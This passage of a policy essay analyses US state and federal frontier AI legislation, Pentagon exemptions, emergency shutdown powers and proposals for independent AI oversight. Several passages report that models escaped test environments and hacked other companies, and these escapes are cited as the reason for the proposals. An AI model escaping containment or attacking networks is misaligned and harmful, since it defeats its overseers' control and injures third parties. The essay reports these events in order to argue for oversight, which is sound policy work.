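SB 53 also does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. If a Pentagon contract forbade a company to reveal a classified deployment, the company would not have to disclose it publicly. A federal agency can therefore create an exemption through the terms of a contract, without a state official's approval. The exemption covers only the duties that a company cannot meet without breaching the contract, whereas Canada's bill would have excluded everything under the defence minister's control.

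Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security. They must explain each redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years. Developers decide what to redact and don't need approval from a security agency.

### Who learns of an incident

Californian developers report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general enforces the law, as TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025) explains. They normally have 15 days to report, but if an incident puts lives in imminent danger, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Office of Emergency Services is allowed, but not required, to pass reports to the federal government after considering the risks to national security.

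New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it to follow California's law closely, but developers will have only 72 hours to report incidents. Their reports will go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, while California's go to an emergency agency. Neither law requires developers to tell the NSA or the Pentagon.

The state laws may also fail to cover the incident that would matter most to national security agencies, the secret copying of a strategically decisive model by a foreign intelligence service. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state definitions of a safety incident require actual harm, such as death or injury, while a federal draft from June 2026 did not. In California, the theft of a model's weights is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, which secret copying by a foreign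 intelligence service would not.

California's SB 53 also allows federal rules to replace its own. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting as equivalent to the state's rules. A developer can then follow the federal version, even if that means reporting only to the federal government. The unpublished framework under Executive Order 14409 would be a poor candidate because it deals with testing before release, not incident reporting. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts, or overrides, it.

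The executive branch's power to override state AI laws without Congress is disputed. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court. The privacy group EPIC has contested every similar federal move since, arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right that a president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order, but its claim about agencies is too broad, because they can override state law by regulation where Congress has given them authority over the subject.

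### Could a state stop a model that the Pentagon relies on?

Under California's current law, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, such as a missing report, but nobody can order a developer to withdraw a model. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments removed that ban.

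California may seek more power over AI. In November 2026, the state published recommendations that include state-set safety standards. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* lists these recommendations among several state and federal proposals that would allow emergency shutdowns, none of which is law yet.

A state shutdown order would face a constitutional obstacle if it interfered with federal work. In 1956 the Supreme Court overturned Arkansas's conviction of a builder who had worked on an air force base without a state licence, because requiring one would have let the state review the federal government's choice of contractor. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that California probably could not apply its ban on private detention centres to the federal immigration agency's contractors.

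Reporting requirements are easier to defend in court. In 1990 the Supreme Court let North Dakota require companies that shipped liquor to military bases to label the bottles and file monthly reports. By analogy, California can probably require a Pentagon supplier to report on its models. It could perhaps also take a model off the civilian market in the state, but it could not stop the Pentagon from using that model. These limits come from the Constitution, so they would also apply to Illinois and New York.

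### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares the three main proposals. The table adds a 2025 bill that names a different department.

| Proposal | Sponsors and status | Who would test models | What could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan, a House Democrat; summary published 19 November 2026 | Private verification organisations | A government blocking power |
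| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator; announced 3 December 2026 | Private verification organisations | Refusal of the approval needed for release |
| SAFE AI Act | House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Republican Celeste Maloy; discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | An order from the Commerce Secretary |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat; unveiled in 2025 | The Energy Department | A ban on selling untested models |

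Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

The FRONTIER Act exists in two versions. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the first with Trahan in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The July version would stop states from passing new laws on frontier developers' transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, according to the essay *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. Trahan's revision does not override stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Trahan announced a revised summary and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service.

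In its July text, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) first dealt with security uses by copying California's exclusion of "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from the definition of catastrophic risk. Its definitions contain no exemption for military models. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, license the private verifiers and adjust the thresholds. The rulemaking section does not require the Under Secretary to consult the Pentagon or the NSA. Executive Order 14409, by contrast, lets the NSA's director set the order's threshold without consulting the Commerce Department.

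Senator Schiff has addressed AI developers and the military in separate bills. The MONITOR Act concerns oversight of the most advanced AI development, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. Earlier, in June, Schiff introduced the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, which would limit the Defense Department's use of AI in lethal strikes and also cover surveillance systems, according to UPI's *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI*. That bill would set statutory limits on uses that most civilian AI laws don't cover.

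Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as a licensing system that would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The comparison is fair for approval before release, but MONITOR would replace companies' voluntary cooperation with a legal duty, overseen by a regulator in a civilian department. Because MONITOR requires approval for release, it might not apply to a model that its developer never releases.

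### A model supplied only to the Pentagon

Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the threshold in the July FRONTIER Act. It supplies the model only to the Pentagon, to break into foreign networks. Over three years, the company has spent $12 billion on AI and earned $3 billion, all from the military.

Under the July text, the company is a "large frontier developer". A model is covered if the company makes it available or uses it in interstate commerce, and a Californian company's sale to the Pentagon in Virginia probably qualifies. The company would have to publish a safety framework covering the model, justify any redactions, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also appear in a public register of frontier developers. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, another essay on the July bill, says the register requires disclosure of who owns them.

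Licensed verifiers would assess the safeguards only of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. This company spends enough, but its revenue is too low for the requirement to apply. If its revenue were twice as high, a verifier would have to examine how it manages the risks of a model in classified use. The bill requires rules for verifiers on subjects including conflicts of interest and the secure handling of sensitive information. It does not require rules on security clearances, although the Under Secretary could add any rules "reasonably necessary".

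*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that the Commerce Secretary could still order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that the company used only internally. But the power presumably depends on the bill's definition of "imminent catastrophic risk", which excludes lawful federal activity. In that case, the secretary could act if the model began attacking networks that nobody had targeted, but not if it was used in a lawful federal operation against a foreign power grid, however many people that endangered.

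Even a valid order to suspend a model might have no effect if the Pentagon had already installed it. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Judge Lin found that the company could not switch off a model after installation. The order would bind the developer, which cannot suspend a copy it has no access to. The Commerce Secretary would need the Pentagon to cooperate, or the president to insist that it do so.

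Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators inside the company would test a model before internal or external deployment, and so before the Pentagon had a copy. The model would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block its release if it seemed unacceptably dangerous. It is less clear whether giving the model to a single military customer would count as a release. The sponsors are still revising the text and could settle this with one sentence in the definitions.

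SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, limit the resources used to develop them, and require a set level of human oversight, whether or not the models are released. A civilian body could therefore slow the development of a weapon's underlying model before the armed forces received it, so the Pentagon would be likely to seek an exemption.

The July FRONTIER Act would probably not apply to a model that the Pentagon trained itself. The bill regulates a developer that is "an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which is unlikely to describe a defence ministry building software for its own use. A defence contractor that adapted someone else's model for a weapon might qualify as a frontier developer, because the bill counts the computing used in the original training towards the threshold. The contractor would have the duties of a large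 frontier developer only if it had also spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years.

### Why the choice of the Commerce Department matters

All three proposals would put the regulator in the Commerce Department. After the June shutdown and the launch of the NSA's testing scheme, the sponsors could have chosen the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. Their choice of Commerce would be strange if the exemptions in AI laws reflected a general plan to hand decisive models to security agencies.

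The department is also not a purely civilian regulator, as the June order against Anthropic showed. A new statute could give it a clear basis for restricting a model inside the United States, which export law did not provide. Jacobs promises emergency authority against models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Export controls and the Pentagon's purchasing powers would remain available unless Congress repealed them.

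The president can dismiss both the Commerce Secretary and the defence secretary, so if they disagreed about a model that the armed forces wanted, the White House would probably decide. The July FRONTIER Act would make the new regulator even weaker, because the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security. Normally, the president nominates under secretaries and the Senate confirms them.

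Trahan and Obernolte's June draft would let state attorneys general opt in to enforcing it alongside the federal government. Trahan's office argued in the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) that enforcement should be shared so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". The argument is strongest when the federal government is the developer's main customer and has a reason to overlook a breach. But attorneys general who opted in would also receive the developer's non-public reports. If a model were supplied only to the Pentagon, details of a secret programme might end up in dozens of state offices.

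The 2025 bill from Hawley and Blumenthal would move AI testing closer to the military. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes mandatory testing in a programme run by the Energy Department, a civilian department with security powers that also maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Under the text on Congress.wiki, the programme would have to develop options for controlling artificial superintelligence if it seems likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". These would be proposals, and Congress would have to pass another law before anyone could take over a company.

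### What the sponsors and critics want

The sponsors of SAFE justify it mainly by how AI companies behave. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs argues that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other firms. Maloy wants outsiders to check developers' work before it is widely used. They did not explain there why the regulator should be in the Commerce Department, and they gave defence and intelligence agencies no role. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff likewise argues for independent monitors inside AI companies, and lists national security among the things AI could disrupt.

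Many of the objections concern how much the regulator could require. In September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government safety standards and mandatory, independent checks on models before both internal and external deployment. These checks would cover a model supplied only to the Pentagon unless Congress exempted it. The revised FRONTIER Act does not include binding federal safety standards, the coalition's main demand. ARI had also objected, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that the July version gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. That gap would matter most for classified models, because outsiders have few other ways to learn of violations involving them.

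Bureau of AI raises a different problem with emergency powers, that a law can authorise a shutdown without specifying what evidence justifies one. The July FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by defining catastrophic risk in deaths and dollars. It does not resolve the hardest case for security agencies, a model that endangers no one at home but would give a rival state a decisive advantage if stolen. The theft would be a reportable incident under the July text, but the danger of a shift in power between states does not by itself meet the definition of catastrophic risk.

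Hashim and colleagues consider timing the biggest weakness of SAFE. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the secretary could stop a model but would lack the standards and embedded evaluators meant to inform that decision, and might have to rely on the NSA's classified tests to know when to act.

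## Arguments about who takes charge, and proposals for settling it in law

The three main proposals in Congress would put a civilian department in charge of dangerous models. Some writers think such a statute would hardly matter, because the security agencies will take over the most powerful AI regardless of the law. Others expect the agencies to run short of legal authority, staff or cooperation, and several have proposed laws that would settle in advance who decides.

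### Predictions of a government project

The best-known early prediction is in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He forecast that the US would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected alarm to build slowly and then dominate Washington within weeks, as alarm about Covid had in March 2020. The trigger might be a model that hacked critical systems by itself, or proof that Chinese spies had infiltrated the leading laboratories. The companies would then merge their work more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

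Aschenbrenner thought AI companies might work with the Pentagon as Boeing does, without being literally nationalised, and sell civilian products once the danger had passed. But he considered licensing and safety standards a "category error", because he thought regulation would be too slow for a period he compared to fighting a war.

Parts of Aschenbrenner's forecast had come true by December 2026. Models had escaped from tests and attacked companies, and officials were examining unreleased models. No merged project was publicly known, though the deadline had not passed. Aschenbrenner also expected Congress to fund the project and provide checks and balances, so even on his account a statute would help decide who ran it.

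In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI (*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, 2025). *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI lab, but concedes that a secure national project would be hard to set up.

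Newer predictions describe a more gradual shift to government control. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, from June 2026, describes a path that starts with reporting and testing, then adds government permission for some releases, and later moves work into classified facilities. An outright takeover would come only if those steps failed or a crisis struck. Four things could speed this up: a model with alarming new abilities, a major advance that officials learned of too late, military dependence on the models, or a Chinese breakthrough.

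Two essays by Anton Leicht show how far opinion moved. In spring 2025, Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* argued that a security takeover was far from certain, because the Pentagon had hired no major AI researchers and bought no large stock of chips. By August 2026, Leicht was writing that a takeover would happen and could at best be softened. He had allowed in 2025 that an outside shock could change that outlook, and the hacking abilities of the 2026 models were such a shock.

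The newer versions are more plausible than Aschenbrenner's partly because they predict less. If a Commerce Department official delaying a launch counts as state control, then state control already exists, but the delay is not evidence that a security agency is in charge.

### What the case for a takeover depends on

Much of the case for government involvement rests on rivalry between states. A company can hardly defend itself alone against a foreign intelligence service. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that without government help it may be impossible to stop determined states from stealing model weights. War on the Rocks (2025) adds that disclosure rules do nothing against espionage, and likens AI laboratories to private nuclear facilities.

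But a company that needs protection can keep control of its decisions. The government can vet its staff and guard its data centres while a different body decides whether a model goes on sale. Even in China, where the state has far more power over companies, the government may not want to take over AI laboratories. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing can already steer them through procurement, computing power and administrative guidance, and that a nationalised laboratory could lose its best researchers.

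Predictions of a takeover tend to leave out part of the nuclear comparison. The US Army ran the project that built the first atomic bombs, but in 1946 Congress passed a statute moving the programme to the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* calls conflict between states and AI companies inevitable because a state must keep its monopoly on force. That may well be right, but the state kept its monopoly on the bomb under civilian control.

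The argument about secrecy is stronger, because secrecy can shift power without anyone deciding that it should. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the question of who may use a model as moving quietly out of open politics and into national security. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, claims that roughly 15 people are improvising US policy and bypassing the civilian standards bodies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (2026). Leicht expects the NSA's influence to grow through small delays. An agency that sees every model first can prolong a test or return a call on Monday instead of Friday, without ever issuing an order.

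This works only while the civilian side lacks clearances and secure computers. Congress can pay for both, as it has for the Energy Department's work on nuclear weapons.

The argument from technical capability rests on a similar gap, between CAISI and the NSA. According to Rasser, CAISI has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. The NSA has far more of both. But CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations, and one think tank estimates that equipping it properly would cost $84 million a year, about the price of a fighter jet. The gap is therefore a budget choice, though the people making the predictions treat it as fixed. It would matter most in a sudden crisis, when there is no time to hire anyone.

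Courts defer to the executive on security, as the D.C. Circuit did when it upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. That case concerned military purchasing. A takeover would need courts to defer in the same way when an agency gives a company orders about its civilian customers, and recent signs suggest they would not. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under emergency powers. Rasser notes that the decision centered on the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to have clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of great economic and political importance. It is unsettled whether courts will apply the doctrine to AI.

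The June shutdown showed how fast the executive's emergency powers can work. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had, but the Commerce Department administers it. The Defense Production Act is not reserved for the Pentagon either. In 2023 President Biden used it to make AI developers report safety tests, and the Commerce Department's export control bureau began writing the detailed rules. The act's broader powers are largely untested, and the government has barely used its power to allocate goods since the Korean War, according to Lawfare. These powers support a prediction that the president will take charge. Predicting that the security agencies will take charge requires the further assumption that the president will choose them over a civilian department, which he did not do in June.

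### Resistance from companies and civilian offices

A direct government takeover would be expensive and slow, and it would raise questions of compensation, intellectual property and constitutional law. Private investors currently pay the enormous cost of new models, and Leicht doubted in 2025 that they would continue if the government took over and the promise of profit faded. When the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) warned of a massive legal fight that could set back the Pentagon's own use of AI.

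These obstacles protect a company's ownership better than its independence. Leicht observes that developers comply with informal requests because they fear something worse, and "never call the bluff". They need the government's goodwill for data centres and chips, and some are frightened by their own models and would gladly share the responsibility. Resistance therefore depends on a company's willingness to say no and accept the consequences. Anthropic did so over the Pentagon's contract terms, but it thanked the administration after the June shutdown.

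Civilian offices can keep their influence by being useful. Leicht cites CAISI, which seemed likely to disappear until officials revived it because its staff were good. Civilian rules also influence the military indirectly. Cheverton advises defence ministries to adopt civilian technical standards and risk-assessment tools where they can, because that saves money and makes commercial products easier to use. Defence officials who follow this advice will depend partly on civilian expertise. But taking part in discussions gives an office less power than a vote would, and Executive Order 14409 gives the Commerce Department no vote on the threshold for testing.

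Some also suspect that predicting a takeover helps to bring it about. Leicht pointed out in 2025 that many who called a takeover inevitable stood to gain from it. Leading developers could use security contracts to shut out newcomers, defence companies wanted customers, and safety advocates hoped that Republicans would accept rules for a weapon that they would reject for a product. *Against Aschenbrenner* compares Aschenbrenner's story to the most dangerous ways great powers have framed existential threats, and faults him for not adequately considering a pause. The prediction could still be right, but these motives are a reason not to treat the number of people repeating it as evidence.

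### Does civilian regulation prevent military control or prepare for it?

Leicht thinks early civilian rules make a takeover by the security agencies less likely, because a law would make officials hesitate to act alone and would keep some knowledge outside the intelligence agencies. He puts particular hope in independent evaluators. If private testers become better than the NSA at examining models, the agency can no longer argue that nobody else is competent.

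*Radical Optionality* argues that governments should act early because they need a long time to build the capacity to regulate well. If they wait until the danger is clear, it may be too late to build anything, and they will use whatever exists, which in 2026 was export control and the NSA. Both arguments for acting early assume that the new capacity will stay in civilian hands, but a trained team of testers would also be useful to a president who wants to move the work to the Pentagon.

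Opponents fear roughly that outcome. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, from the free-market think tank R Street, treats licensing, reviews and state shareholdings as forms of the same central control. It quotes David Sacks telling conservatives to think harder about the regulations they are considering. Ball told the 80,000 Hours podcast that his big concern was locking in a bad system and so creating the world that regulators wanted to avoid.

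Some plans combine civilian regulation with consolidation under the state. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes domestic regulation alongside an American-led project with allied governments. If the project went well, it could absorb the remaining private developers by getting the best chips first. The paper admits that this might reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to one.

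The fear assumes that the state would find it harder to take control without the civilian machinery. The US has come close to testing this. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes how President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, including its scheme for reporting safety tests. Seventeen months later, the same administration still shut off two models, using a trade law. One case cannot settle the matter, but it suggests that removing civilian rules does little to limit the state's power and leaves it with less information when it acts.

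The opponents have a stronger case against particular powers. With a register of large computing clusters, for instance, a future government would know where to send its inspectors. Whether that helps a security agency depends on who may see the register and for what purpose. A legislature can limit both by law, but a later legislature could remove those limits.

### Rasser's security review agency

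The most detailed proposal comes from Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. In July 2026, Rasser called on Congress to create an independent agency that examines the security risks of frontier models, and to give it a narrow legal power to act on what it finds. Without that power, the government would have to resort to export controls again, and without the agency, it would issue orders based on untested claims.

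Developers would submit each frontier model for a 30-day review before release. If someone reported an acute threat from a model already in use, the agency would have 72 hours to check the report and could then impose a temporary order. It would owe the developer a full written decision within 30 days, or the order would lapse. The developer could challenge the result in court. The remedies would rise with the danger:

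| What the agency finds | What it could require |
|---|---|
| A narrow way around the safeguards | A repair and monitoring |
| A moderate increase in what a malicious user can do | Release on conditions, narrower access, more detailed logs |
| A high-risk ability with safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions and controlled access |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order, with a classified review |

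The proposal addresses the failure in June, when officials acted on a company's private report. If the agency had existed, Amazon would have taken its findings there, and Anthropic might only have had to repair a filter. But the table alone would not have settled the dispute. Anthropic would have argued for the first row and the government for the third, so the outcome would have depended on the agency's testers.

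Skeptics doubt that anyone can judge such a model in 72 hours when developers test their own for months. Rasser answers that the agency would be checking one specific claim about a model it had already examined. This answer is convincing for a reported bypass, but less so for a newly discovered ability that the first review missed. Another drawback is that a dangerous model would stay online while the testers worked.

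To keep industry from capturing the agency, Rasser proposes staggered fixed terms for its leaders, public funding instead of industry fees, several competing evaluators, and an expiry date that forces Congress to renew the agency. He claims that the risk is "strictly less" than under a system that depends on which executives can phone which ministers. That claim is too strong, because a captured agency with a mandatory review could hold back every new competitor, whereas the June order hit one company for a short time. R Street cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who ran the board that regulated American airlines and concluded that the industry had captured it so thoroughly that it had to be abolished. Rasser's safeguards are sensible, but capture can take decades to show, as it did at the airline board.

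Fixed terms would protect the leaders of Rasser's proposed agency only if the courts let Congress limit the president's power to dismiss them, and the Trump administration has fought such limits. The Commerce Department would also keep its older powers, so an impatient secretary could bypass the agency by sending export letters about hosted models unless Congress barred such letters. Rasser would borrow staff from the NSA, which would solve the shortage of experts but give a security agency a way to influence the new one.

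### Independent oversight of what happens inside companies

A review before release comes too late for a model that escapes during testing. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, cite the summer's escapes to argue for independent oversight, on the premise that advanced AI has changed from commercial software into a strategic national asset. Foundation for American Innovation's *Control Failure* draws a similar conclusion from one of those escapes. It calls for expert institutions to monitor development inside the laboratories, because rules tied to a model's release would miss models that only the company's own staff use.

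The proposals differ on who should watch and who should act:

- Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) would let accredited private evaluators assist, but only the government could impose binding consequences. Developers would report every quarter on how far they had automated their own research, and within four business days if something important changed.
- Leicht likes the model of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and can demand evidence but cannot regulate anyone. He would go further and give such powers to private investigators.
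- Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to set up an AI Security Institute. Its announced tasks are to provide technical expertise and support the assessment of strategic risks, according to LawAI's *Germany Establishes an AI Security Institute* (2026).

All of these address the problem that a security agency may be the only public body that knows what a model can do. An investigator that cannot give orders is also less likely to be captured by the companies it examines, because they have less to gain from influencing it. But someone else must then act on its findings. If a cabinet secretary does so using an export law, better information might have improved the June decision without making it any more accountable.

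Opponents of Rasser's plan, as he summarizes them, object that a government that accredits private evaluators creates "a capture mechanism dressed up as oversight". The objection applies here too, at least where the evaluators depend on the developers for their fees. Classification is the harder problem, because an independent investigator who finds that a model can break into military networks may be unable to publish the finding. The public would then have to trust a body it could not check.

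### Narrower exemptions and orders that expire

Civil society groups in Europe asked for a narrower exemption when the EU was drafting its AI Act, and wanted each exception to be justified as necessary and proportionate. A law like this might let an agency head exempt a named system for a year if they stated in writing which civilian rule the system could not meet and why. A judge or inspector with a security clearance would check the statement.

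This would deal with officials who stretch the term "national security", as Spain's government did over its software for electricity subsidies. It would be much less useful against secret legal reasoning, because when nobody outside the agency can read a written justification, its value depends on how good the reviewer is. Guariglia (2026), in a statement for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns that AI greatly strengthens surveillance that already rests on mostly classified interpretations of the law.

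Defence officials have practical objections. Cheverton warns that restricting AI for domestic policing could raise the price of tools for counterterrorism and covert surveillance, because suppliers would have fewer customers. A duty to justify each system would also cause delays, though a general approval for routine software could reduce them. A narrower exemption would not protect a company from an agency that wanted to control it.

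Time limits directly restrict an agency's power over companies. An order that lapses unless officials prove their case puts the burden of proof on the government and prevents a hurried decision from becoming permanent. The conditions attached to a limit matter more than its length. The June controls lasted 18 days, so Rasser's 30-day limit would not have shortened them, but the requirement to check Amazon's claim first would have helped Anthropic. The one-year limit on orders under the Invention Secrecy Act does little because officials can keep renewing them. Rasser's version is stricter because no restriction could continue without an independently validated finding.

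The usual objection is that a deadline could force the government to lift a restriction while a threat persists, for example if testers needed two months to understand a new kind of attack. A legislature could allow extensions with a court's approval. Short orders also make it more likely that a lawsuit ends without a ruling, as Legion LegalTech's did. American courts sometimes decide a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and always ends too quickly to litigate, but the customer would have to show that it expected to face another order.

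A time limit also has no effect unless the government issues an order. When OpenAI restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 under pressure from the administration, there was no known order that could expire. A statute could require officials to record any request to delay a model and report it to Congress within days. Companies that want to stay on good terms with the government might still delay a model because they sense that officials want them to, before anyone makes a request.
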